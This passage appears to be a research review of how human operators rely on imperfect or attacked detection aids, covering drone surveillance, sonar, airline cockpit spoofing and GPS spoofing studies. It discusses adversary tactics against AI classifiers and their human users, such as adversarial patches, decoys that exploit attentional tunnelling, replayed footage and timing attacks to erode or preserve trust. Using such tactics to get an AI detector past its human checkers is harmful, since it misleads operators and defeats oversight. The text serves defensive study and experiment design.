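When trucks are rare, extra false alarms make alerts much less believable but hardly change how reliably silence indicates that no truck is present. Extra misses make silence less reliable. They also make alerts somewhat less believable, because a smaller share of them are true, so the effects of the two kinds of error overlap even in theory.

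The model predicts that people with an aid prone to false alarms will respond slowly to alerts or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. It predicts that people with an aid prone to misses will respond promptly to alerts but keep checking the raw picture when there are none, which takes time from their other work. Both predictions assume that people know, or find out, which errors the aid makes. An operator who doesn't know that her aid has started missing trucks has no reason to check more often.

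### Simulated flights with three kinds of aid

Wickens and colleagues tested these predictions with 39 student pilots in a drone simulator. The pilots flew to a series of targets, zoomed in to answer questions about them, and looked for small camouflaged targets on the way. They also watched gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

One group had no aid. The other three groups heard a sound when their aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect, another gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the last missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which error to expect more often. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

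| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet periods** | | | | |
| Time looking at the camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| **Busy periods** | | | | |
| Delay before looking at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| System failures found | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

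Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges more and at the camera view less. They also seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, although the differences between the groups were only marginally significant. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges within four seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid.

Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look, more than half the time a failure lasted. After looking, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect aid, presumably because they were checking whether the alert was correct. In busy periods they found only 42 per cent of the failures, far fewer than pilots with no aid. Yet about three-quarters of their alerts were correct. In the 1,000-frame example, false alarms leave only a fifth of the alerts correct, so an operator would have more reason to delay.

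Both imperfect aids were therefore worse than no aid at detecting failures in busy periods. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, such aids stop being useful below about 75 per cent reliability, but people may continue to depend on them.

These results apply better to known weaknesses than to hidden attacks, because the pilots who checked for misses had been warned. An operator who does not know that the aid has begun to miss trucks would probably behave more like the pilots with the perfect aid, who spent the least time on the gauges. Layout also matters, because the pilots had to look away from the camera view to check an alert. A box on live video appears over the scene itself, so checking it may take less effort.

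### False alarms also weaken reliance on silence

The pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although their aid missed only one failure. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied this with automation that made many more errors.

In one experiment, 32 students had to keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had an aid that caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another group's aid gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures. A third group had a perfect aid, and a fourth had no aid.

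The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But during silent periods they did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. False alarms weakened both their compliance with alarms and their reliance on the aid's silence.

Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. Students responded to true alerts in an average of 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid, 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid.

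Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do wider damage because people notice them immediately but may notice a miss late or never. Someone who keeps seeing errors may conclude that the aid is generally poor, without considering which of its answers are wrong. The constant alerts may also have distracted the students from the joystick.

If drone operators react the same way, flooding a detector with false alarms might prompt them to search unmarked ground more carefully, which would work against an adversary trying to hide a truck. But operators who spend 40 minutes checking false alarms may not have time for a careful search.

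The students were also good at catching misses. They agreed with the aid in only 5 per cent of the cases where it missed a failure, compared with 35 per cent of its false alarms. But they expected misses, had only one gauge to watch, and saw a green or red flash after each trial showing whether they had been right. A surveillance operator facing an unexpected attack would have none of these advantages.

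### When misses are as noticeable as false alarms

If false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily, making misses equally noticeable should reduce the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people who used a collision-avoidance aid to monitor drones. When the errors were equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms.

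Behaviour still differed as Meyer's model predicts. People complied with alerts more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. They could apparently tell whether to doubt its alerts or its silence, even though their overall trust was about the same in both cases.

When an attack hides trucks, operators usually can't see the misses, so their trust may not fall. A drop in trust would also be weak evidence of an attack, because trust can fall when an aid hasn't changed. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 military personnel search sonar images of the seabed over more than 24 hours without sleep. The participants' trust in the automatic cuing aid declined over that time, although the aid's behaviour and their detection accuracy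 stayed the same.

Trust ratings may be an especially poor guide to whether operators check unmarked ground. Yamani (2025) reports in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation on the collision-avoidance experiment, that changes in trust helped explain how errors affected compliance but not how they affected reliance on silence. Chancey and Handley had earlier suggested in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that people have separate kinds of trust in an aid's signals and in its silence. If so, an operator could rate an aid low overall because its alerts annoy her, yet still assume that ground without a box is empty.

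Yamani also describes the experiment's error rates of about 30 per cent as unrealistically high. People who encounter errors that often have many chances to learn the aid's weaknesses. An operator whose aid has been right 98 per cent of the time might need much longer to work out what kind of error an attack was causing.

Other research doesn't consistently find false alarms more harmful. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people responded faster to bags containing a target when their aid was prone to misses. But the study found no general difference between the effects of misses and false alarms on response time or accuracy.

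*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* summarises earlier work as finding that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses do. That makes sense for checking pills, where a false alarm makes a pharmacist look again and a miss could send the wrong medicine to a patient. The consequences of each kind of error may matter in surveillance too. An analyst who can dismiss a false detection at a glance might tolerate many of them, but a border patrol that drives an hour to investigate each one probably wouldn't.

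### Telling people the false-alarm rate

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) used a task that resembles drone surveillance more than watching gauges does. Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images while software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine.

Everyone used the software at two thresholds. At the stricter one, it gave six false alarms and missed 11 mines per hundred images. At the looser one, it gave 12 false alarms and missed five mines. It was right on 83 images in a hundred at both thresholds. The researchers told only one of the two groups the false-alarm rate before each block of images. Neither group received feedback on its answers during these blocks.

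People who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily when the software gave more false alarms, although mines were no more common. They seem to have followed the software's boxes. People who knew the rate were about equally ready to report a mine in both settings, and they trusted the software more.

The information did not significantly improve their ability to find mines. The software did not help much either. People were right on 81 to 82 per cent of images with it, compared with 84 per cent in a later block without it. The later block is a fairer comparison than their first unaided block, where they scored 70 per cent, because they had practised by then.

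More false alarms made the uninformed group more willing to report a mine, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. This was probably because they were novices with no feedback and often couldn't tell that a box was wrong. The rise in false alarms was also much smaller than in the 1,000-frame example. A drone operator would easily see that many boxes over bare fields were wrong, but a modest increase in boxes over dark shapes under trees might persuade her that there were more trucks.

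Telling operators an aid's normal error rates could also mislead them during an attack, because the rates would no longer be accurate. An operator who has learned to expect false alarms on 2 per cent of empty frames might notice a jump to 20 per cent. But if she has been told that the aid misses 5 per cent of trucks, she could become more confident that unmarked frames are empty, even when an attack has raised the miss rate to 60 per cent. Knocton and colleagues did not test what happens when the stated rate is wrong.

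### Boxes that draw attention away

Even a correct box can make an operator miss something else. In the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that cues pointing out targets on a display helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called attentional tunnelling.

When an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people found it more often if the cues were only partly reliable. They may have looked around more because they trusted the cues less. If so, an aid that has worked well for months would narrow an operator's attention more than a less reliable one.

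*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024) supports the basic finding. In experiments, including one in virtual reality, cues relevant to the task drew people's attention and made them worse at searching for targets that had no cue. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem, satisfaction of search, in which people stop looking once they have found a target. They warn that people may also assume the software has already marked every target.

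An adversary could exploit this with a decoy. Suppose the adversary parks a plywood truck in an open field and hides a real one at the edge of a nearby wood. The detector marks the decoy, so the operator zooms in to identify it, and the wood leaves the camera's view. She might not search the wood even after zooming out, because she has already found a truck. The adversary needs the detector to work normally on the decoy and to miss only the real truck.

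The laboratory effect may not apply equally to every hidden object. An operator looking for trucks might still notice a second truck beside a box, but she could more easily miss something she wasn't looking for, such as a group of people on foot.

### Errors on easy pictures

How operators respond to an error also depends on how easy the image was to read. An operator who can see a truck in an open field knows at once that the aid has missed it, but she may never find out if the truck is a grey smudge under trees.

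Errors on easy cases can reduce people's reliance on an aid even where it works well. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid made mistakes on easy-to-detect targets but was perfect on difficult ones, where people most needed its help. People then trusted and relied on it less.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured this reaction one decision at a time. Participants studied a series of images and then did 40 trials in which they tried to pick out an image they had seen before. In each trial they answered alone, saw an aid's recommendation, answered again and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. The loss was marginally larger when the participant had first answered correctly. Failures changed trust more than successes did.

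These experiments used ordinary errors. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used real adversarial changes to images, so it is one of the closest experiments to an attack on a drone's vision. The results cover 225 people, recruited online, who sorted photographs of birds into nine categories with help from an image classifier that was normally 96 per cent accurate.

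Each participant classified 16 photographs, five of which the researchers had altered to make the classifier name the wrong bird. For some groups, the researchers chose the five at random. For others, they chose photographs they expected people to feel sure about, based on how much an earlier group of 179 people had agreed on each bird. Participants then classified ten more photographs of medium difficulty, without any attack, and the classifier was right about all ten.

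After attacks on the easy photographs, participants' final answers matched the classifier's less often than after attacks on randomly chosen ones (*p* = .031). The effect was small, with the choice of photographs accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. Trust was also lower, but not significantly (*p* = .07). It made no detectable difference whether the classifier's wrong answer was a random bird or the one the software rated least similar to the photograph.

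The switch fraction did not differ significantly, which makes the result harder to interpret, because the reliance fraction also depends on how often people agreed with the classifier from the start. If *A* is the share of initial agreement and *S* is the switch fraction for a whole group, then

reliance fraction = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *S*

Suppose two groups both switch to the classifier's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements. If one initially agrees with it on 50 per cent of photographs and the other on 45 per cent, their reliance fractions are 0.80 and 0.78. The second group looks less reliant only because it knew fewer of the birds. Switch fractions are based on fewer decisions and are therefore noisier, so the real groups may still have differed in their willingness to switch. But the experiment doesn't clearly show that attacks on easy photographs made people reject more advice.

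The study by Lu and colleagues also can't show how much an attack reduces reliance, because it compared different choices of photographs to attack and had no group whose classifier worked normally throughout. They then simulated an attacker who estimates a person's trust from their past decisions and uses that estimate to choose when to strike.

The results suggest that an adversary who wants drone operators to abandon an aid should make it fail on trucks that are easy to see. Lu and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make the software especially robust on easy cases, or to plant easy cases as traps that reveal an attack. An adversary who only wants to get one truck past the operator has more to gain from making the aid miss it in a difficult picture, because the operator won't lose trust in the aid if she never finds the truck.

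## Do operators react differently to an attack than to a fault?

When an aid misses a truck or marks an empty field, the error can look the same whether the software failed or an attacker caused it. The operator has to guess the cause, and her guess should affect what she does next. No published experiment seems to have shown operators the same errors with different explanations. Experiments with simulated cyberattacks on airliners suggest that people mostly handle an attack as they would a fault. In an experiment with ground vehicles, the operators who became more suspicious did not make better decisions.

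### Why the cause should matter

Faults follow patterns that an operator can learn, and they usually stay within one component. A broken camera on one drone, for example, doesn't affect the next drone's camera. An adversary, however, can change methods once the operator has adapted, and may also have corrupted the source she would use as a check.

Suppose an operator no longer trusts her detector and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a truck is hidden in a wood. She sends a second drone, whose detector normally finds 90 per cent of such trucks and never gives false alarms, and it finds nothing. If the first detector just had a fault, the chance of a truck falls to about 9 per cent (0.05/0.55).

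If an adversary caused the failure and had an even chance of hiding the truck from the second detector too, that detector would find only 45 per cent of trucks. When it finds nothing, the chance of a truck therefore falls only to about 35 per cent (0.275/0.775). The operator could reasonably move on after a fault, but during an attack she should look again by some other means.

The cause of a failure also affects how an operator should interpret a recovery. A run of correct detections after a repair is good evidence that the detector works again, but after an attack, the adversary may have paused to let the operator's trust recover before the next one. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, this is the best plan for an adversary making two attacks.

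An operator who suspects an attack every time a detection box flickers has to check everything herself, so the aid saves her no time.

### What counts as suspicion

Someone who distrusts an aid expects it to be wrong, while someone who is suspicious hasn't made up their mind. In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield define suspicion as simultaneously being uncertain, putting extra mental effort into explaining what is happening, and thinking that someone may intend harm. An operator who blames a flickering box on a dusty lens is uncertain but not suspicious. If she is certain that someone has hacked the drone, she isn't suspicious either, because she has stopped considering other explanations. Bobko and colleagues argue that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it.

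*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force, describes a 20-statement questionnaire that measures suspicion. People rate their agreement with each statement from one to five. For example, "I felt like I was being taken advantage of" measures perceived ill intent, and "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual" measures mental effort.

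The report also predicts when suspicion arises. Software that always performs badly should cause little suspicion, because users know what to expect, while software that sometimes performs well and sometimes badly should cause more. Busy people should be less suspicious because suspicion takes effort. If so, an operator watching four video feeds might notice the same odd box as a colleague watching one, but be less likely to wonder whether someone had caused it.

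To test these predictions, the researchers had 261 students choose routes for a military convoy with advice from software. The advice was always good, always bad or mixed, and some students had only 15 seconds for each choice. The training warned every student that enemy agents might have hacked the software, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated the same bad advice if they had believed it was a fault.

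Calhoun and colleagues also summarise two smaller findings about how suspicion changes. In a study of 370 people, preliminary results showed suspicion rising, levelling off and then declining. A crew might therefore not stay suspicious for a whole shift. In another experiment, 31 people watched videos of students suspected of cheating. Group discussion increased suspicion, especially when one member of the group was secretly working for the researchers and voiced doubts. This suggests that one suspicious operator might alert a whole crew, or mislead it.

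### Attacks with and without an alert

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested 32 Air Force officers in eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated detector called Sentinel was supposed to warn them of cyberattacks, but it missed an attack in some missions and gave a false alarm in others.

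The officers' suspicion rose when an attack occurred, with or without an alert, but not when an alert occurred without an attack. Gay found in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* (2017) that such an alert could still prompt operators to search more widely for information, and that search could then lead to suspicion. The officers therefore seem to have become suspicious because of what they saw in the mission, not simply because Sentinel had warned them.

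The officers had the most trouble with attacks that Sentinel missed. They looked for more information, took longer to respond and differed widely in what they did. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2 per cent of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9 per cent as over-reliance. When Sentinel gave a false alert, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable. The percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, which would be the total if each of the 32 officers completed two missions of each kind. Each officer's two responses are probably related, so the effective sample is smaller than 64.

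Across the experiment, greater suspicion was associated with worse performance by the officer and Sentinel as a team, measured by the quality of the decision and the time it took. Suspicion may not have caused the worse performance, because an attack without an alert is a hard problem that could both raise suspicion and lead to poor decisions. A false alert is easier, since the officer can check the vehicle, find nothing wrong and carry on.

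The evidence on response time is also inconsistent. Gay reported a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean more suspicious operators responded faster. That is hard to reconcile with the slow responses to the missed attacks.

An attack on a drone's detector could be even harder to notice. The officers evidently had some reason for suspicion even when Sentinel gave no alert, but an operator may get no such clue when the detector misses a truck.

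### Airline pilots and false signals

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how 30 airline pilots responded to attacks on cockpit systems. All were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to larger Airbus aircraft. Each flew the same half-hour route four times in a simulator, once for practice and three times with an attack. The simulated attackers sent false radio signals using equipment that would cost up to about $15,000.

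One attack set off a false ground-proximity warning, which tells pilots to pull up, when the aircraft was about to land. Twenty of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing and described this as an automatic response to the alarm. Seven of the ten who landed had recognised the alarm as false. When it sounded again on the next approach, nearly all the remaining pilots ignored it or had already switched it off.

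Another attack made the collision-avoidance system detect aircraft that did not exist. This system first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the other aircraft comes closer, gives an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots must follow within seconds. All but one pilot followed these instructions while the system was in its normal mode, and on average they followed 4.5 false instructions before switching it to warnings only. Six pilots also changed course or altitude on their own initiative to avoid the false aircraft, and two returned to their departure airport.

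The third attack was less obvious. A radio beam normally guides an aircraft to the right part of the runway, but the attackers' beam led to a point about two kilometres farther along, and no alarm sounded. Twenty-six pilots noticed a problem and abandoned their first approach, on average at 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to correct their course and land.

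Nine of the 26 then used satellite navigation to land, eight kept the landing system's horizontal guidance but ignored the false vertical beam, and six landed by eye. Two asked air traffic controllers to guide them by radar, and one used a radio beacon. Twenty-five of the 26 would not have trusted the vertical beam on another approach.

| System | Pilots who switched it off or gave it up | Pilots who gave up only part of it |
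|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | 12 of 30 (40%) | – |
| Collision avoidance | 11 of 30 (37%) | 15 kept only the traffic warnings |
| Landing guidance | 11 of 30 (37%) | 8 kept only the horizontal guidance |

These add up to 34 of 90 cases, or 38 per cent, which matches the overall share in *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study. Two of the counts are inexact. The 11 for landing guidance includes only pilots who abandoned the landing system because they could not tell which part was wrong, and excludes seven who also did not use it but landed by eye or with the beacon. The count for the ground-proximity warning is 12 in the record of pilots' actions but 18 in another passage of the later version.

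The pilots said they switched systems off because the alarms distracted them and responding took time from flying. Most of those who disabled the ground-proximity warning were sure of their position and saw little risk in doing without it. Some pilots recognised the collision-avoidance system's orders as false because they normally receive one a year at most, or because air traffic control could not see the other aircraft. Three suspected the orders were false but kept obeying because they thought turning the system down was riskier.

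All of this resembles how pilots deal with a fault, and Smith and colleagues say most participants handled the attacks that way. But no group in the experiment faced ordinary faults, so it can't show whether believing in an attack changed anyone's response. The pilots were probably also more alert than on a normal working day, because they knew the study was about cyberattacks. They all experienced the attacks in the same order, and the experimenter explained each one after the flight, so by the last flight they had already learned about two. On the other hand, they flew without a second pilot, which many of them found limiting.

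Smith and colleagues argue that crews should handle an attack much like a fault, since both stop a system from working properly, and that training should extend existing fault procedures to cover attacks. This makes sense for an airliner whose crew mainly needs another way to land, but it is less convincing for surveillance, where an adversary may be using the disruption to hide something and can watch how the operator responds.

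### When switching off helps the attacker

Switching off a system is reasonable when its false alarms do more harm than its protection does good. The pilots had good weather and broadly flat ground, and some knew the airport. In cloud over mountains, a pilot who disabled the ground-proximity warning could not make up for its loss by looking out of the window. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash would then have completed an important step without interfering with the aircraft's controls.

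Whether an operator blames false alarms on a fault or an attack matters because an adversary may choose to cause them when there is something to hide. Suppose an operator's detector is marking so many empty fields that she considers turning it off, which would lower her chance of finding a truck by 30 percentage points. If a fault is responsible and a truck passes in only two of every 100 such hours, she would miss an extra 0.6 trucks per 100 hours. If an adversary is causing the alarms to hide passing trucks, and one passes in 40 of every 100 such hours, she would miss an extra 12, or twenty times as many, even though the false alarms are just as distracting in both cases.

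This calculation assumes that the detector still finds real trucks. If the adversary has also hidden the trucks from it, the detector does little but distract, and the operator would do better to turn it off and search another way. The operator therefore needs to know which part of the aid has failed. The eight pilots who ignored the false vertical beam but kept using the horizontal guidance had worked out which part to distrust. This would usually be much harder for an operator looking at unmarked video, which has no equivalent of the runway lights that showed the pilots they were too high.

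### Slower responses to cyber events

The closest evidence from drones comes from Stutts's (2020) dissertation, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Trained aviators, video gamers and people with neither background supervised several simulated drones from one control station. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events. Aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and the third group did worse. Task load also affected how accurately operators responded to the cyber events.

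The delay could mean that operators were considering whether someone was deceiving them. It could also mean that the cyber events were harder to recognise, or that the control station gave fewer clues about them. Stutts calls for more research on how to alert operators to such events, which fits the second explanation. A study could separate these explanations only if both kinds of event looked the same on the screen.

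Airline pilots also seem to have less attention to spare during an attack. In a 2018 experiment, Patrick Gontar and colleagues attacked the ground-based navigation signals that pilots were using. According to Smith and colleagues, the pilots lost some of their capacity to monitor the flight, and warnings reduced this loss.

### When people blame something else

People are unlikely to suspect an attack if an ordinary explanation seems good enough. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, reports a 2023 online survey in which 100 car owners in the United States judged pictures of a stop sign and a road. In some pictures, attackers had altered the sign or put a dirty-looking patch on the road to confuse self-driving software. The participants noticed that the altered objects looked different, but they had not been told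 that these were attacks.

Each participant also watched one of two videos, each about 11 seconds long. In one, a self-driving car overshot an altered stop sign. In the other, the dirty patch made the car veer into an oncoming truck. Participants wanted to take control in both cases, but on average they did not believe either failure was due to an attack. Some blamed ice or wet patches on the road.

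A driver could therefore react correctly to the immediate danger while misunderstanding its cause. The misunderstanding might matter only later, when the driver decides whether to turn the automation back on. A driver who blames ice might turn it back on at the next dry road, which could have another adversarial patch. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and answering questions about short videos is very different from supervising a car.

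People may also fail to suspect an attack because they think the software can read the altered object. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, showed 230 people 88 pictures of 11 kinds of road sign. Some pictures were normal, some were scrambled, and others had been altered by one of two attacks, one clearly visible and the other almost invisible. Participants rated AI as less capable than themselves at recognising the signs, but still overestimated how well it would read the attacked ones.

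The size of that mistake depends on which AI the participants had in mind, since an attack computed for one model may not fool another. The statements they rated referred only to "current AI technology". Still, the result suggests that people judge how hard a picture is for software by how hard it is for them. A drone operator who does the same will assume that the detector can pick out any truck she can see. If it misses one she spots under the trees, she may blame the leaves or the light, which are often the cause.

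### Including people in robustness tests

Fan and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that tests of an AI system's robustness should include the person who uses it. In a standard test, an attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer. But when a person makes the final decision, the attack succeeds only if that person also does not overrule the wrong answer.

The effect of an attack can depend greatly on how much operators rely on the detector. Suppose a patch hides trucks from a detector in 60 per cent of cases. If operators find half of the trucks the detector misses, 30 per cent of the patched trucks go unnoticed. If they rely on the detector so heavily that they find only a tenth of the trucks it misses, 54 per cent go unnoticed. A test of the detector alone would not show this difference, because the patch and the detector are the same in both cases.

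The argument for including people is strong and doesn't depend on the paper's simulation. Fan and colleagues support it with earlier experiments in which people's reliance on an AI changed with its performance, their self-confidence, the risk and the time available. Some of the other evidence they cite conflicts. For example, some researchers found that people trust AI more on difficult tasks, while others found that they trust it less.

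Their predictions about how people respond to a series of attacks are much more speculative. In the simulation, the person's new reliance score is a weighted average of the old score and the latest result:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × latest result

The simulated person uses a cut-off of 0.7 to decide whether to follow the aid. Two attacks over ten tasks did more damage than any other number, because more frequent attacks made the person stop following the aid. But the researchers had built that reaction into the decision rule.

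The choice of α can also determine whether a person keeps following the aid after an attack. If the old score is 0.8 and the attack produces a result of 0.3, an α of 0.2 gives a new score of 0.40, and the person stops following the aid. An α of 0.8 gives a new score of 0.70, and the person keeps following it. Fan and colleagues assume a low α when they derive their timing results, so that the latest result counts most, but they set it to 0.8 in the simulation. Only an experiment with people could show which value, if either, is realistic.

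The model also has no term for what the operator believes caused an error. A fault and an attack with equally bad results lower reliance by the same amount, and good results afterwards restore it in the same way. The simulation therefore assumes that people react to attacks as they do to faults, which nobody has tested. An operator who thought an adversary was active might stay wary after a few correct boxes, which would make the plan of attacking, waiting and attacking again less effective.

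The researchers also assume that an attack never fools the operator directly. That is reasonable for a patch that leaves the truck in plain view, but not for substituted footage.

### The experiment that is missing

No experiment has studied reliance during a real attack on a drone's vision, and nobody seems to have compared attacks with faults. Even Lu and colleagues, who used altered bird photographs, did not make that comparison.

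A direct test would give every operator the same aerial video and detection aid. After about 40 minutes of good performance, the aid would miss the same trucks at the same times for everyone. Just before the misses began, the researchers would tell one group that the aid had developed a fault, another that an adversary might be deceiving it, and a third that its performance might have changed for unknown reasons. The three messages would have to be equally urgent, because a stronger warning could by itself make people more careful. A fourth group would see the same misses without any message, as most operators would in a real attack.

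The researchers could then measure how often operators searched unmarked ground, whether they turned the aid off, and how long they took to use it normally again after it recovered. They could also let operators consult a second drone, whose detector worked for half of each group and missed the same trucks as the first for the other half. If operators who expect an attack understand that an adversary may have corrupted the second drone too, they should be less willing to accept its answer. Suspicion theory predicts that they would also search harder. The results from the officers with Sentinel don't show whether these operators would find more trucks or only take longer.

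Such an experiment would need many more operators than the existing experiments had. Suppose half of those who believe there is a fault check the unmarked ground, compared with 70 per cent of those who suspect an attack. Researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The two main experiments tested 62 officers and airline pilots altogether. Testing each person under all three explanations would require fewer people, but an operator who had already experienced a simulated attack would probably expect another one.

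## Can operators notice that a drone's sensing is under attack, and what helps them?

An operator can catch some attacks by comparing what the drone reports with a source the attacker has not corrupted. People do this fairly well when a warning identifies the drone to check. There is much less evidence that they would make the comparison unprompted.

### Comparing the camera with the map

GPS spoofing makes the map disagree with the camera view. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment on whether people can spot this mismatch. Its 36 participants each flew two 18-minute missions in a simulator, one with three drones and one with six. Their main job was to steer the drones around hazard areas and count road junctions in the camera view at each target.

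Each participant received 15 warnings that a drone might be under attack, eight real and seven false. They could compare the drone's camera view with its position on the map, then either send the drone home or dismiss the warning. With no formal training in the task, they correctly judged 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false warnings, compared with about half if they had guessed.

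Twelve participants lost at least one drone by judging wrongly. The published results give this as 17 per cent, which matches 12 of the 72 missions; 12 of the 36 participants would be 33 per cent. The twelve seem to be participants rather than missions, because the results also describe how often each played video games.

Supervising six drones instead of three made no significant difference to these judgments, although the drones suffered about three times as much damage from hazard areas. Participants who spent longer on their checks were less accurate (correlation −0.375). Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't show that hurrying would help.

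Participants used road patterns as landmarks in 59 per cent of 641 checks and were wrong in 15 per cent of those, compared with about 20 per cent when they used terrain or buildings. They chose their own landmarks, so the lower error rate may reflect roads being visible where the comparison was easy. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) identified two main checking strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to correct detection.

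These results have three important limits. Participants always received a warning 10 to 20 seconds after an attack began, so the experiment measured how well they could verify an attack rather than whether they would notice one. The attacks also turned the drone at least 30 degrees off course, which is much easier to see than a slow drift. Finally, the camera always showed the true scene.

### Without a warning

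In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots no warning that false satellite data would change the heading, distance or speed on their displays during three simulated flights. No alarm sounded. On one flight, the pilots could have discovered the problem by checking the moving map, which the researchers could not falsify.

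All 30 pilots seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. They spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the group of displays that carried the false data. On average they reacted after 47 seconds, and the most experienced students were about ten seconds faster than the beginners. The statistics for that comparison look doubtful, because the stated cut-off for significance doesn't match a test of 30 people in three groups. A fast reaction did not always mean a correct diagnosis. Some pilots noticed the odd speed, decided that the airspeed indicator was broken and began the wrong procedure.

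Durieux and colleagues recommend teaching pilots early to cross-check their instruments. Their setup was harsher than a normal flight because it left out backup systems and air traffic control, but a drone operator facing an attack that no software has detected is in much the same position.

### Choosing when to check

If operators rarely start a check themselves, the software could prompt them at chosen moments. Elfar and colleagues worked out when to prompt them by treating the mission as a game between the drone, its operator and an adversary. The drone moves one square at a time across a map and has only an estimate of its position. At each step, the adversary can push it slightly off course, for example north-east instead of north. A larger push would set off automatic detectors.

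The chance that the operator's check succeeds depends on how different the drone's real surroundings look from the expected ones. To estimate this, the researchers asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of places looked, then trained software to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. Another program searched for routes and checking times that worked well whatever the adversary did.

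In this analysis, the longer the drone flew before a check, the less reliable the check became. One likely reason is that the adversary can steer the drone to more places as time passes, and one of them may look like the expected place. In the example mission, the operator had to make more than four checks before the program could guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack. The model behind these results leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and assumes that repeating a check doesn't change how well people do it.

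For a drone flying to the wood where the truck is parked, the best time for a check might be over the last road junction, because stretches of forest look much alike. Scheduled checks take some of the operator's time, but the aid works normally between them.

### When the adversary controls the camera

Comparing the camera view with the map fails if the adversary has corrupted the camera view. The operator can still search the unmarked ground if the attack is an adversarial patch, but if the footage has been substituted, she needs evidence from a source other than the camera feed.

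Checking a drone's video against a map can help operators a little. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* recommends comparing the drone's coordinates with its imagery, because a mismatch could indicate either spoofing or replayed video. But if an attacker replayed an old recording of the same location, the recording would match the map and the check would miss it.

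The survey also describes software that calculates where shadows should fall from the drone's location, the time and the position of the sun. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan θ on flat ground, where θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. A truck three metres tall would cast a shadow of 5.2 metres with the sun at 30 degrees and 3 metres with the sun at 45 degrees. The shadows in an early-morning recording would therefore be too long if it were replayed at noon. But a recording made at the same time the day before would have almost identical shadows, and on an overcast day there may be no shadows to measure.

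An operator could also turn the camera at an unpredictable moment. A simple replayed recording would not follow the movement, although an adversary able to generate false video live might reproduce it. Other options are radar, a person on the ground, or a second drone with a different detector and a separate video link. All of these checks take time, so an operator who used them constantly would lose much of the benefit of the aid.

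### Automatic comparison between sensors

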